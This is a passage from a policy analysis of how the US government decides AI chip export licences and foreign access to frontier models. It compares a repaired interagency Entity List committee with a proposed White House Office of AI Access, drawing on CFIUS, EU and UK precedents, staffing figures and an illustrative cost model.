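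The claim of authorship comes from a press release by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS may have been conceding defeat, or it may have wanted chip companies and foreign governments to know whom to blame. Either way, the press release is unusually good evidence about who held power, because agencies normally have an incentive to look in charge and rarely advertise that someone else wrote their regulations.

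BIS's formal power still mattered, because Treasury and the National Security Council needed it to issue the rule. BIS will also have to administer the rule. Its staff are the named contacts, and the bureau receives companies' comments and will decide each licence application. If a judge or a senator asks why a threshold was set where it was, the officials who answer may not be the ones who chose it.

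The outcome of these fights could affect how far America leads China in computing power. Rhodium Group estimates that enforcing the controls on remote access and smuggling, and rolling back licences for Nvidia's H200 chips, would raise America's available computing power in 2027 from six times China's to twelve times. It thinks a muddled policy is more likely, partly because influence in the White House keeps shifting.

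### A task force above the committees

The president can also create a new body above the existing ones. Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, is still at work in December 2026, and its 120-day period ends on 1 February 2027.

The task force has one big advantage over the End-User Review Committee. If two departments deadlock, its leaders can take the matter straight to the president's office without waiting for a chair to circulate anything.

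A president can create a task force like this on his own authority and tell the departments to cooperate with it, but he can't give it powers that Congress has given to someone else. Overseeing the intelligence agencies doesn't entitle Clayton to license chip exports or block a bank account. If the task force decides that Malaysia should get fewer chips, BIS still has to issue the rule, whoever drafts it.

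This makes a task force good for settling a dispute or drawing up a plan, but poor at handling a steady stream of cases. Companies cannot file applications with it or hold it to a deadline. When it disbands, the departments will go back to their old committees unless the president has changed those too.

### Common rules and national licences in Europe

The European Union divides the same work among its member countries. Regulation 2021/821 gives all 27 members a common list of dual-use items and common rules for exporting them, but national authorities grant the licences. A German company applies to Germany's export office, and a licence from any member country is valid throughout the Union.

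This arrangement encourages companies to shop around for a licence, so the regulation has two safeguards. If the goods are in another member country, that country has ten working days to object. Its objection is binding, but silence counts as consent, as it does in Washington. If one country has refused a sale, any other country that receives an application for essentially the same transaction must consult the first before deciding. The second country can still grant the licence, but must then notify the other members and the European Commission and explain why.

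Members can also act before the rest agree. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for certain advanced chip-making machines that weren't on the EU's common list, and it didn't need an EU vote to do so. In some cases, other members can choose to apply a country's national list to their own exporters.

No European official therefore issues licences for the whole EU, as Commerce does for the United States. A country that considers a buyer dangerous can immediately refuse its own exporters' sales and warn the other members. The drawback is that 27 authorities may interpret the same rules differently. The Commission chairs a coordination group where they exchange information, but the group can't overturn a licence.

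The United States shouldn't copy the whole system, since letting State and Commerce each issue their own chip licences would cause chaos. But the duty to explain is worth borrowing, because Commerce would have found it harder to delay acting on the Megaspeed case if it had owed every other department a written reason.

### Repairing the committee

The president could repair most of the Entity List procedure without Congress, by amending Executive Order 12981 and directing BIS to rewrite its supplement.

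First, any member should be able to force a vote. A department would send its proposal and evidence to all the members at once, and the 30 days would start then. The chair would still run the meeting but couldn't prevent it. Treasury should have a permanent vote at every level, partly because it knows a lot about shell companies and partly because five voters are less likely to tie than four.

The one good reason to delay a vote is that a listing can alert the target of a criminal investigation. The Justice Department should be able to postpone a vote once, for 60 days, by giving the committee written reasons. That argument would have been weak in Megaspeed's case, because the company had known it was under investigation since agents turned up in June 2025.

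The committee also needs a default for when a member hasn't voted by the deadline. It would be safest to copy the licensing rule, so that a silent member loses its vote and a majority of the votes cast decides, provided at least three members have voted. A tie would go up to the next level, as it does now, which would have 11 days to decide. Listing the company automatically would be tougher, but it would let a single department blacklist any foreign firm by filing a proposal and persuading the others to delay their votes.

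Each member should record its vote and its reasons, including any dissent. Officials may dislike this, and some will bargain by phone before the meeting so that the record shows agreement. Even so, a file with five signatures would have shown the president in June who was holding up the Megaspeed listing, which he instead learned from a television interview in November.

Finally, Commerce, which chairs the committee, shouldn't control when a decision takes effect. Only Commerce can legally issue the notice, so the president's order should require it to publish within five working days of a final decision. Commerce could appeal during that time but could not simply delay. A secretary from outside Commerce should keep the file and certify the date of the vote. The same secretary should serve the two higher bodies, where the committee's chair now acts as secretary for listing disputes.

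| | Now | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 days start | When the chair circulates the proposal | When a member sends it to the others |
| Treasury | Votes "where appropriate", with no regular seat on appeal | Votes at every level |
| Postponement | Only if all members agree | Also once, for 60 days, at Justice's written request |
| A member that doesn't vote | No stated consequence | Loses its vote |
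| Votes and reasons | No duty to record them | In the file, with dissents |
| Publication | BIS, with no deadline | Within five working days |

If State had proposed listing Megaspeed on 1 June 2026 under the repaired procedure, the committee would have had to vote by 1 July. On Bessent's account, the listing would have passed by at least three votes to two, and if Commerce hadn't appealed, the notice would have appeared by about 9 July. The actual notice came four and a half months later. Two appeals would have added about a month.

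Faster listing risks more mistakes, and a company listed by mistake needs a unanimous vote, or a department willing to appeal for it, to get off the list. If it becomes easier to force a vote, the member that proposes a company should have to attach a summary of the evidence, and the other members should have time to check it. Thirty days is probably enough for a company that BIS has been investigating for two years, but it may be too short for a subsidiary added to the proposal at the last minute.

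The repairs would also do little against a president who doesn't want a company listed, because every voting member works for him and he can tell them how to vote. At most, the procedure can make him give that order himself, instead of leaving a committee chair to stall the listing.

BIS could still avoid the committee by sending letters to individual companies, as it did to Anthropic. The committee also has no say over OFAC, so Treasury would gain a permanent vote on Commerce's list, while Commerce would have no vote on Treasury's. Lutnick could fairly object to that. In response, the president could require OFAC to consult the committee before sanctioning an AI company, without giving the committee a veto.

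## Second design: a specialised interagency office with an advisory board

Even a reformed committee would consist of people who work for separate departments. Each member argues for their department, votes and returns to other work. A specialised office would have full-time staff working on AI access and a head accountable for the results.

Such an office could take two forms, and a third, much bigger idea often gets mixed up with them:

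| | Secretariat | Deciding office | Consolidated agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides a case | The departments, as now | The office's director, after hearing the departments | The agency's head |
| What happens to BIS and OFAC | They keep all their powers | BIS gives up some AI cases; OFAC keeps its powers | Both move into the new agency |
| Who can create it | The president | Congress | Congress |

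A secretariat that keeps the files and follows up on late replies would help, but it couldn't have made Commerce publish the Megaspeed listing. An office with the power to make decisions could have done so only if Congress had given it that power, because ECRA puts the Commerce Secretary in charge of running export controls.

### The foreign-investment committee

The closest American precedent is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. It works a lot like an office, with a permanent staff employed by Treasury, which chairs it. Eight other departments and White House offices have seats. The Director of National Intelligence has no vote but assesses the threat from each buyer for the committee.

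Treasury usually picks a co-lead agency that knows the business, such as Defense for a maker of missile parts or Energy for a power company. The analysis covers what the buyer might do, how exposed the American company is, and how bad the damage would be.

By law, the committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. The president then has 15 days to decide, so a case can take 120 days. A company with a simple deal can instead file a short declaration and get an answer in 30 days, but the committee may still require a full notice.

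Treasury's annual report for 2024 lists 325 filings, 116 of them declarations and 209 full notices. A little over half of the full notices went on to an investigation, so companies can't count on an answer in 45 days. Even 120 days isn't guaranteed, because parties that run short of time can withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the clock. Dozens do so in a typical year.

The committee can also negotiate a mitigation agreement, in which the companies accept conditions in return for approval. A buyer might promise to keep customer data in the United States or to let only American citizens run certain systems. Officials monitor more than 200 of these agreements and can fine companies that break them. In 2024 they announced a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile.

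Only the president can block a deal. In December 2024 the committee could not agree on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel and sent it to President Biden, who prohibited it. Five months later President Trump allowed it under an agreement that gave the government a "golden share" in the company. The new terms partly explain the difference, but a good process doesn't stop two presidents from reaching opposite decisions on the same deal.

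### What carries over to AI

The co-lead arrangement is worth copying. The NSA could have led the analysis of the Fable 5 jailbreak, and Treasury could have led the work on who owned Megaspeed. In each case, one named agency would have had to put its conclusions in writing.

Mitigation agreements also suit AI. Anthropic's promises to the government in June 2026 roughly amounted to one, but Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls. A proper agreement would list the conditions, name the official who checks them and give an end date.

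The clock doesn't carry over, because test results would go stale before a 120-day case was finished.

AI developers also lack an incentive to file. Companies bring their deals to CFIUS largely because clearance gives them a "safe harbour", which means the committee can't normally reopen a deal it has approved. The new office could offer developers a similar incentive by promising not to restrict a cleared model for six months. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when Lutnick's letter arrived. The promise would have to cover only the version that officials tested, and lapse if serious new evidence appeared.

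The biggest difference is what officials can undo. CFIUS reviews one buyer at a time, and years after a purchase the president can still order the buyer to sell the company. A hosted model may have millions of unidentified foreign users, and no order can recall published weights.

### Britain's joint unit

Britain's Export Control Joint Unit brings together officials from different departments without transferring legal powers between them. It sits in the Department for Business and Trade and includes staff from the Foreign Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Business Secretary grants or refuses licences. The Foreign Office advises on matters such as human rights and regional conflict, and the Ministry of Defence advises on risks to British and allied forces. The unit has long aimed to finish 70% of standard applications within 20 working days and 99% within 60.

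The president could set up something similar in Washington within weeks by telling State, Defense, Energy, OFAC and CAISI to send staff to work at BIS. The staff would share one set of files and could settle many disagreements in person.

But the British unit has the same conflict of interest as Commerce, since its host department also promotes exports. It also leaves out financial sanctions, which belong to a separate office in the Treasury. And a joint unit wouldn't have solved the Megaspeed problem, because officials from State and Defense would have known exactly who was handling the case but would still have had no power to move it forward.

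### The proposal to merge the agencies

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it on China, has proposed going much further. In November 2024 it asked for a senior official to seek allied support for export controls, as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported, and for a joint task force under the national security adviser. A year later it asked Congress to consider a single "economic statecraft entity". The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) names four offices to merge:

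- BIS, from Commerce
- OFAC, from Treasury
- the Office of Export Control Cooperation, from State
- the Defense Technology Security Administration, which reviews exports for the Pentagon

The State Department office is an odd choice because it mainly helps foreign governments build their own export controls. Most of the department's staff who review American licence applications work in other offices. But the commission allowed for "other appropriate organizations", so Congress could add those offices.

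The new agency would report to one cabinet official or to the president, "unencumbered by the interagency processes". It would belong to the intelligence community and have enforcement powers like Treasury's. The commission proposes this mainly because China and Russia keep evading the controls, and responsibility for enforcing them is spread so thinly that nobody makes it a priority.

Two commissioners, Mike Kuiken and Leland Miller, made a fuller case in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Kuiken argued that export control and sanctions decisions "languish" with mid-level officials because nothing forces them up to anyone senior. Miller objected to the incentives created by having an under secretary run export controls for a Commerce Secretary whose bigger job is to promote American business.

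The Megaspeed case supports Miller's argument better than Kuiken's. By Bessent's account, the dispute had already reached cabinet level, and the listing was still delayed for months. A merged agency would have removed Commerce's hold on the file. It would also have removed the pressure from other departments that wanted the listing, so the result would have depended on who ran the agency.

Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, raised the related problem that wherever the agency sits, other officials will still want to promote exports, keep oil prices low or protect the financial system. Miller agreed that the agency would need a national economic security strategy above it. That seems right, but a president could also write such a strategy without merging any agencies.

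The commission acknowledged that the merger is "likely a multi-year process". In the meantime, it wanted an intelligence unit inside BIS, staffed partly by analysts from the intelligence agencies. Kuiken also acknowledged a jurisdictional problem in Congress, where several committees have a stake in these powers. The commission let those committees decide where the agency should go.

The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), which came out on 18 November, doesn't include the merger. In its *Recommendations* for 2026, the commission instead asks Congress to give an existing Commerce office, which deals with foreign technology in American networks, its own statute, money and staff. Another recommendation would have the National Cyber Director publish an annual list of foreign companies that help China's hackers. Treasury and State would then have 180 days to decide whether to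 sanction each company, and Defense would have the same time to decide whether to bar it from contracts. The deadlines would coordinate the departments' decisions, but each department would keep its own powers. The commission hasn't said that it changed its mind about the merger, and it may have seen no need to repeat the recommendation.

No bill in Congress appears to have taken the merger up. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* notes that Congress often doesn't act on the commission's ideas. Members have tried to repair BIS instead:

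- House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes a bill that would make BIS decide licences within 90 days and order an audit of its reviews.
- The BIS License Administration Enhancement Act would create new expert committees. It would also make Commerce publish the standards that officers apply when they start from a presumption of denial, according to the text from the U.S. Congress. It has passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Global Sanctions' *Licence Enhancement Act passes House Foreign Affairs Committee* (2026).
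- A bill from Senators Marsha Blackburn and Mark Kelly would speed up changes to the Entity List, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn proposes legislation to expedite changes to nation's Entity List* (2026).

All of these bills expire on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Rhodium Group reports that Democrats swept the November midterms, so any successor bill will start in a Congress with a different makeup.

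### What the statute should say

An office that makes decisions only about AI would be much smaller than the merged agency, and Congress could create it without moving the staff who handle sanctions on Iranian oil or export controls on machine tools. The hardest choice is where in the government to put it.

Commerce has the licensing staff and the staff who test models, but it also promotes exports. Treasury has OFAC and runs CFIUS, but Bessent announced the suspension of the Affiliates Rule after trade talks with China, so Treasury has mixed motives too. The Pentagon buys frontier models and has had a dispute with one of their developers.

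That leaves the Executive Office of the President as the least bad location. The Office of the US Trade Representative is already there, with a Senate-confirmed head and a staff that has ruled on thousands of companies' requests for tariff exemptions. The danger is that the president's political advisers could easily put pressure on the new office, though they can already do that to the Commerce Secretary.

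The core of the statute could read as follows:

1. There is an Office of AI Access in the Executive Office of the President. The president appoints its Director for four years, with the Senate's consent.
2. The Director decides whether to restrict foreign access to a named frontier model or its unpublished weights, whether to grant a licence for AI chips when departments disagree, and whether to add a company to the Entity List, or remove it, because of its dealings in AI.
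3. BIS decides all other export licences and OFAC decides all sanctions. The Director may ask either for a decision in a related case, and it must reply with reasons within 15 days. CAISI and the NSA test models.
4. Any department may open a case, and a company may ask for clearance. Within two working days, the Director names a lead department, which writes the analysis and recommends a decision.
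5. The Director decides within 30 days and may approve access on written conditions. If the Director misses the deadline, the lead department's recommendation takes effect.
6. A cabinet secretary may appeal to the president within five days. The president has ten days to change the decision, after which it stands.
7. BIS publishes or sends out a final decision within two working days.
8. The Office has its own line in the federal budget and its own permanent staff. Other departments lend it officials for two years at a time, and the Office repays their salaries.
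9. Departments may share licensing, sanctions and test records with the Office despite other confidentiality laws. Everyone who handles those records must keep them confidential.

A contested case would take at most 45 days, half as long as the present route to the president. Emergencies need a faster procedure, and companies need their own appeal. Under the seventh paragraph, Commerce would still issue the notice of a listing but would no longer decide when to issue it.

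Nobody knows how many cases such an office would get. Suppose it gets 250 a year, somewhat fewer than CFIUS, and each takes case officers, engineers, lawyers and intelligence analysts a combined 30 working days. That is 7,500 days of work a year, or about 34 people working 220 days each. Ten more people to monitor agreements and 16 for management, computing and security would bring the staff to 60. At $250,000 each for pay and overheads, they would cost $15 million a year, and secure computers and premises might add $10 million. The total of $25 million is two and a half times CAISI's present budget, but only about 8% of the $301 million that BIS wants for enforcement.

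About 40 of the 60 staff should be permanent, so that someone remembers why the office decided past cases as it did. The other 20 would be on loan from BIS, OFAC, State, Defense, Energy, the NSA, CISA and CAISI. They would contribute their departments' knowledge, but the departments themselves should still make any formal objections. Otherwise, officials on loan would have to choose between the office and their home department in every hard case.

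The new office would need enough staff for its mandate. The National Cyber Director's office had a few dozen staff and a very large mandate in mid-2026, and had recently lost some of its AI staff, according to Horizon. For short jobs, the new office could also borrow vetted outside experts from the "AI National Security Strategic Reserve", which the president told the federal personnel office to create in June.

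Congress should fund the office. CFIUS charges up to $300,000 for a filing, which works because many different companies pay. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, and an office that depended on their fees would have a strong reason to keep them happy. A separate budget line also makes cuts easier to see. Members of both parties objected to proposed cuts at BIS, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*.

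The case system should use the shared definitions and give each case one number, one file and a running clock that every department can see. It needs an unclassified part for most of the work and a separate classified part. It should also log who opens each file, since the contents would be very valuable to a rival company.

Kuiken distinguishes between access to intelligence and integration with it. An office with access gets answers when it asks questions, while an integrated office has intelligence staff whose job is to find out what it needs before it asks, as Treasury's sanctions officials have had since the reforms that followed the September 11 attacks. The Director of National Intelligence should therefore assign analysts to the AI office permanently and give it a threat assessment within ten days of the start of a case. The office's Director and all its case officers would need Top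 Secret clearances, which can take many months, so vetting should start before the office opens.

### An advisory board

The office will also need outside experts, and many of the best have money at stake. The researchers who found the Fable 5 jailbreak worked for Amazon, which has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, sells access to Anthropic's models and makes competing ones. They may well have been right about the flaw, but an official who relied on them would want a second opinion from someone with less to gain or lose.

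BIS has taken advice from technical advisory committees for decades. Their members come largely from the companies that make controlled products, and usually hold security clearances. The proposed License Administration Enhancement Act would set up new committees for ten subjects, including chips and AI. Their members would sign non-disclosure agreements, serve three-year terms and report to Congress, according to *Cramer, Kim Introduce Legislation to Ensure American Export Security*, from Senator Kevin Cramer's office.

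Three-year terms are sensible because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. The non-disclosure agreements stop a chip company's engineer from passing a rival's secrets to his employer, but they don't stop him from recommending a threshold just above his employer's best-selling chip.

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 adds some protection. It requires an agency to give each advisory committee a written charter, balance its members' points of view, announce its meetings and have a federal official attend them. The public can attend unless the meeting deals with matters such as classified information or trade secrets.

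Federal ethics law distinguishes two kinds of board member. "Representatives" speak openly for an industry or group, and the main conflict-of-interest rules don't apply to them. "Special government employees" give independent advice for up to 130 days a year, and it is a crime for them to work on a particular matter in which they have a financial interest, unless an exemption or waiver applies.

One exemption lets special government employees advise on a general rule if it affects their outside employer only as part of a larger class. But in AI, a rule for "all frontier developers" might cover only three or four companies, so a board member who works for one of them would in effect be advising on their employer's own case.

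The board could have 13 members. Nine would be special government employees from universities, federally funded research centres, security research and former government service. They would hold Top Secret clearances and would not work for, contract with or own shares in an AI developer, chip maker or cloud company. The other four would openly represent developers, chip makers, cloud companies and AI customers, and would attend only the unclassified sessions.

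This would exclude some highly qualified people. An engineer who left a frontier lab last year, for example, may hold millions of dollars in shares that are hard to sell. The board can still call such people as witnesses, with their interests on the record, and question them before the members discuss the matter alone.

Financial forms don't catch everything either, because they can miss personal ties. Horizon recorded that Jensen Huang sat on the President's council of science advisers in mid-2026 while he ran Nvidia, but his stake in chip policy was widely known. Personal ties can be harder to see. Board members should have to declare close ones to companies under review, and be removed if they hide any.

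The board should advise on test methods, thresholds and definitions, and review a sample of closed cases each year. It should have no vote on live cases and normally shouldn't see them. A vote would give government power to people nobody had elected or confirmed, and industry experts could learn their competitors' plans from the case files. If the Director needs technical help with a live case, one or two of the nine independent members can provide it after a new conflict-of-interest check.

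The board would publish its advice within 30 days, with dissents and a classified annex if necessary. The Director would then have 60 days to accept the advice or explain publicly why not. Without this requirement, the office could appoint prestigious members and ignore their advice.

A public board also gives companies a proper way to be heard. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that BIS has been concentrating on enforcement and talking less with industry. When officials stop consulting companies openly, those with the best connections will make their case privately.

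### Bottlenecks, capture and lost expertise

The most practical objection is that the office will become another bottleneck. Meeks and Issa say BIS already has a historic backlog, and a second office could easily make it worse. If the office received 250 cases a year and took 30 days on each, about 20 would be open at any time. If 500 cases arrived in a year and the staff could handle only 250, the office would end the year with another year's work waiting.

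The main protection is to send the office few cases. BIS would keep handling uncontested licences, and the lead department's recommendation would take effect if the Director did not decide in time. A department might therefore delay its analysis so that its recommendation takes effect by default. To prevent this, a department that is late should lose the lead, and the Director should have ten more days to decide without it.

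Capture is a more serious worry. A company that wants a favourable ruling would have to win over one Director instead of five departments. The disputed reports about Nvidia's contact with officials during the Megaspeed inquiry give some idea of how that might look. The office should log every contact with a company about a case, and the Director and senior staff should be barred from working for AI companies for two years after they leave. The departments' right to appeal matters more than either rule, because it stops a captured Director from burying a case. None of this would stop a president from doing a company a favour, and putting the office in the White House complex might make that slightly easier.

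The departments may also lose expertise if the new office takes their best people. Merging BIS and OFAC would make this risk greater, since most of their work has nothing to do with AI. The smaller office borrows 20 people for two years, and they should return knowing more than when they left. But few ambitious officials will go if they expect to miss a promotion in their own departments. The statute should guarantee them their old grade when they return, and the departments should count the posting in their favour when choosing who runs export controls next.

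## Choosing between the two designs

Interagency committees have decided export cases for thirty years, and auditors have documented many of their faults. The specialised office is easy to overrate because nobody has built it, so its faults are not on record. The table compares an office that can decide cases with a committee whose procedure the president has reformed by adding forced votes, recorded reasons and a deadline for publication.

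| | Repaired committee | Office with deciding powers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 90 days on paper before a case reaches the president, often longer in practice | 45 days at most on paper | Good for the committee; conjecture for the office |
| Accountability | Several departments, each with a recorded vote | One Director who answers for the decision | Mostly conjecture |
| Expertise | Deep, but information gets stuck between departments | A small staff that sees the whole file | Audits for the problem; none for the cure |
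| Resistance to capture | A company must win over several departments, or the chair | A company must win over one Director | Conjecture |
| Legal change | An executive order and new BIS regulations | An act of Congress | Strong: the statutes settle it |
| Transition cost | Low | About $25 million a year and 20 borrowed officials | Indirect, from past reorganisations |
| When leaders disagree | A vote by a deadline, then up to three appeals | The Director decides, then one appeal to the president | One well-documented quarrel, over Megaspeed |

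The office's advantage on accountability is smaller than it looks, because the June letter also had one official's name on it. Congress can already force some disclosure. In November 2026 a committee chairman used ECRA to publish information about Nvidia's and AMD's licence applications for China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

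Capture is harder to predict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative*, in 1985 the Reagan administration took export licensing away from the part of Commerce that promotes exports, to separate the two jobs. Forty years later, critics still complain that the two jobs conflict. A new location might not protect an AI office from capture for long either.

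### What slows the committee down

The average licence took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a July 2026 letter to BIS that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. The formal procedure was the same in both years, so it can't explain the increase. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) points to staff turnover and a long government shutdown, among other causes. Either could slow a new office just as much.

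Some exporters report much longer waits. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents said their licences took more than 180 days on average. But the survey had only 31 substantive responses, and companies with a grievance were probably more likely to reply.

The best evidence of a structural fault comes from an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS processes applications in an unclassified system, sends them to other departments through a classified system run by the Defense Department, and keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a separate classified website. Only a few people at Defense and Energy can access that website. Energy officials don't always know that a report on a buyer exists, so they may not look for it.

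Officials at the reviewing agencies told GAO that they sometimes recommend refusing a licence only to start the dispute process, because BIS then has to share more information. This can delay an exporter's licence by weeks even when the agencies don't actually disagree about it.

Defense also identified seven licences from which BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. Defense officials found out only when they looked up the old licences as precedents. BIS replied that it had removed conditions from five of the seven, and that those conditions either repeated the exporter's own promises or didn't apply to the sale. That may be true, but BIS should have told the other departments.

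These faults make a strong case for a shared file, which doesn't require a new decision-maker. In October 2024 BIS began using a screening tool, built with the NSA, to check the foreign parties in licence applications against intelligence records. Staff had been doing this by hand for about 800 applications a year, and the tool could cover all 40,000 or so, according to Axelrod (2024), in *Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement Matthew S. Axelrod Delivers Remarks*. In its first two months it screened more than 7,300 applications and flagged over 420 licences for closer review. Axelrod ran enforcement at BIS and had an incentive to praise the tool, but even half that improvement would be impressive for a change that moved nobody to a new agency.

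### The four single things

The Obama administration tried to reform the whole export control system. It began a review in August 2009, and the following April Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed a single control list, a single licensing agency, a single agency to coordinate enforcement and a single computer system. The president could do most of the early work in the three-phase plan himself, with notice to Congress for some changes, but reorganising the agencies in the final phase needed legislation.

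The plan for a single list made the most progress. Officials moved less sensitive military items, such as many aircraft and vehicle parts, from the State Department's munitions list to Commerce's list, and the first Trump administration completed the transfers in 2020 by moving certain firearms. But officials never merged the two lists, and they postponed a plan to sort the items on both into three tiers of control.

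The single licensing agency was never created. In June 2010 the national security adviser, Jim Jones, announced plans for an independent agency, governed by a board of cabinet secretaries, that would take over licensing from BIS, OFAC and the State Department's arms-export office. The Congressional Research Service records that the administration never made a specific proposal for it, so Congress had nothing to vote on.

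President Obama signed an order creating a centre in Homeland Security to coordinate enforcement, with deputies from Commerce and Justice. It opened in 2012. Seven years later, GAO found that investigators and intelligence agencies still hadn't agreed on procedures for working together through it. The centre is probably the closest precedent for an AI secretariat, since it was small, needed no legislation and didn't change any agency's powers. The delay suggests that the departments should write the procedures before the secretariat opens.

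The departments didn't end up sharing a single computer system either. Commerce, State and Defense all began using the Pentagon's database, but BIS used it only to send cases to the other departments. The departments did have a modest success in combining their blacklists into one searchable list of more than 24,000 names, which exporters use all the time.

Auditors repeatedly found that officials had moved work between agencies without planning who would do it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2012) recommended that the agencies assess how the new lists would affect their compliance work. Before control of firearms exports moved from State to Commerce, GAO reported that the extent of the effect on both agencies' resources was unknown. After the move, GAO made 12 recommendations, including that Commerce fill staffing gaps and address possible conflicts in the duties of staff who check on exported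 guns.

Most of the reform's achievements came through executive action. Supporters of a deciding office should take that seriously, because their design depends on Congress.

### What a merger costs

Congress did act to create the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which began work in 2003 with 22 agencies that had different cultures and computer systems. GAO had already found that even easier reorganisations can take years, according to DHS's *GAO High-Risk Management*. In January 2003, GAO put the new department's creation on its list of high-risk government programmes.

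Part of that problem was still on the list 22 years later, according to *Department of Homeland Security* (Currie, 2025). The department had made progress, including a clean audit of its financial statements every year from 2013 to 2024. But auditors never gave a clean opinion in those years on its internal controls, the checks meant to ensure that its financial information is reliable. The department aims to fix this by November 2029. Its disaster agency, FEMA, was still using six separate systems for finance and purchasing.

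Putting agencies under one boss didn't produce common definitions quickly either. In July 2021 GAO asked DHS to settle on common terminology for "targeted violence", and in February 2025 the department was still reviewing a draft.

Blaming all this on bad management would be unfair. Currie puts the department's record of carrying out GAO's recommendations at 84%, against 70% across the government. DHS, with a budget of about $60 billion, is also far larger than a 60-person AI office, which wouldn't have to combine existing agencies' payrolls. The comparison fits the proposed merger of BIS and OFAC much better. That merger would be far smaller than DHS, but it would disrupt export licensing and sanctions for years while China's developers kept working.

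### One case through both designs

Suppose a developer has a new model that is very good at finding software flaws, and BIS requires a licence for foreigners to use it, as it did for Anthropic's models in June. The developer wants to open it to 200 vetted security teams at banks, hospitals and power companies in 20 allied countries. CAISI has already tested the model. State and Energy support the request, but Defense worries about the teams in three of the countries.

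| By day | Committee | Office |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer applies to BIS | The developer asks for clearance |
| 2 | | The Director names Defense as lead department |
| 9 | BIS refers the application to State, Defense and Energy | |
| 10 | | Intelligence analysts report who might try to misuse the model |
| 30 | | The Director overrules Defense and approves all 20 countries, with extra monitoring in three |
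| 35 | | The time to appeal runs out |
| 37 | | BIS sends the approval |
| 39 | Defense objects to three countries | |
| 53 | The Operating Committee's chair approves all 20 countries on the same conditions | |
| 58 | The time to appeal runs out, and BIS issues the licence | |

The office is 21 days faster, but its day count comes from a draft statute and is therefore only illustrative. The committee's day count is based on current legal limits, which BIS often misses.

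Speed matters only if it is worth more than the mistakes it causes. A simple way to compare the designs is:

Expected cost = (chance of wrongful release × harm) + (chance of wrongful refusal × loss) + (days of delay × daily loss)

All the inputs are illustrative. A wrongful release, in which a hostile government gains a team's access, does $1 billion of harm. A wrongful refusal costs $200 million, mostly because allied companies leave flaws unfixed. Each day of delay costs $1 million for the same reason. The committee makes fewer wrongful releases than the office (2% against 3%) but more wrongful refusals (10% against 8%), because several departments can object in it.

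- Committee: (0.02 × $1,000m) + (0.10 × $200m) + (58 × $1m) = $20m + $20m + $58m = $98m
- Office: (0.03 × $1,000m) + (0.08 × $200m) + (37 × $1m) = $30m + $16m + $37m = $83m

The office wins by $15 million. Its own running costs hardly matter, at about $100,000 a case if it spends $25 million a year on 250 cases. But the result is fragile:

| Change to the inputs | Committee | Office | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
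| None | $98m | $83m | Office |
| A wrongful release does $4 billion of harm | $158m | $173m | Committee |
| A day of delay costs $200,000 | $52m | $53m | Committee, just |
| The office has a backlog and takes 60 days | $98m | $106m | Committee |
| The committee takes 76 days | $116m | $83m | Office |
| The office makes as many mistakes of each kind as the committee | $98m | $77m | Office |

With everything else unchanged, the preference reverses if the harm exceeds $2.5 billion, a day of delay costs less than about $290,000, the office takes more than 52 days, or the office's chance of a wrongful release rises above 4.5%.

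The 76 days in the table is the average wait for chip exports to allies such as Canada, Japan and the UK in early 2025, according to industry data cited in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The error rates are based on almost no evidence, because nobody systematically records which approvals turned out to be mistakes. BIS refused only 2% of applications in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Marine Link, so wrongful refusals of ordinary licences must be rarer than the 10% assumed here for a frontier model.

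The office therefore suits cases where delay has serious consequences and the possible harm is limited. The committee is better for more dangerous cases, where giving another department the chance to object justifies a three-week wait. An office could provide the same check by requiring a second department's agreement before it released the most dangerous models, although it would lose some of its speed.

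BIS could also keep many cases involving allies out of both queues. Since 2011, a licence exception has let exporters send many controlled items to trusted countries if they notify BIS and get written promises from the buyer. The broadest terms apply to 36 of these countries. A similar exception could cover vetted security teams once officials had cleared the model.

### People and money

Both designs depend on BIS having enough staff, since it would still issue the licences and catch violators. The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024. Over roughly the same period, annual applications rose from 24,782 to 37,943, or from about 114 per position to about 174. GAO found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and hadn't done a bureau-wide one since 2016.

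Congress gave BIS $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*). For 2027 the bureau asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*). Most of the new staff would be investigators. Kessler (2026) told Congress that the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, and its officials overseas from 25 to 65. The bureau also wants 38 engineers, who would help decide whether products need a licence and testify in criminal cases.

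More investigators would help BIS combat smuggling, but they would do little for a developer waiting for an answer. To decide AI cases faster, BIS needs more licensing officers and engineers who understand models.

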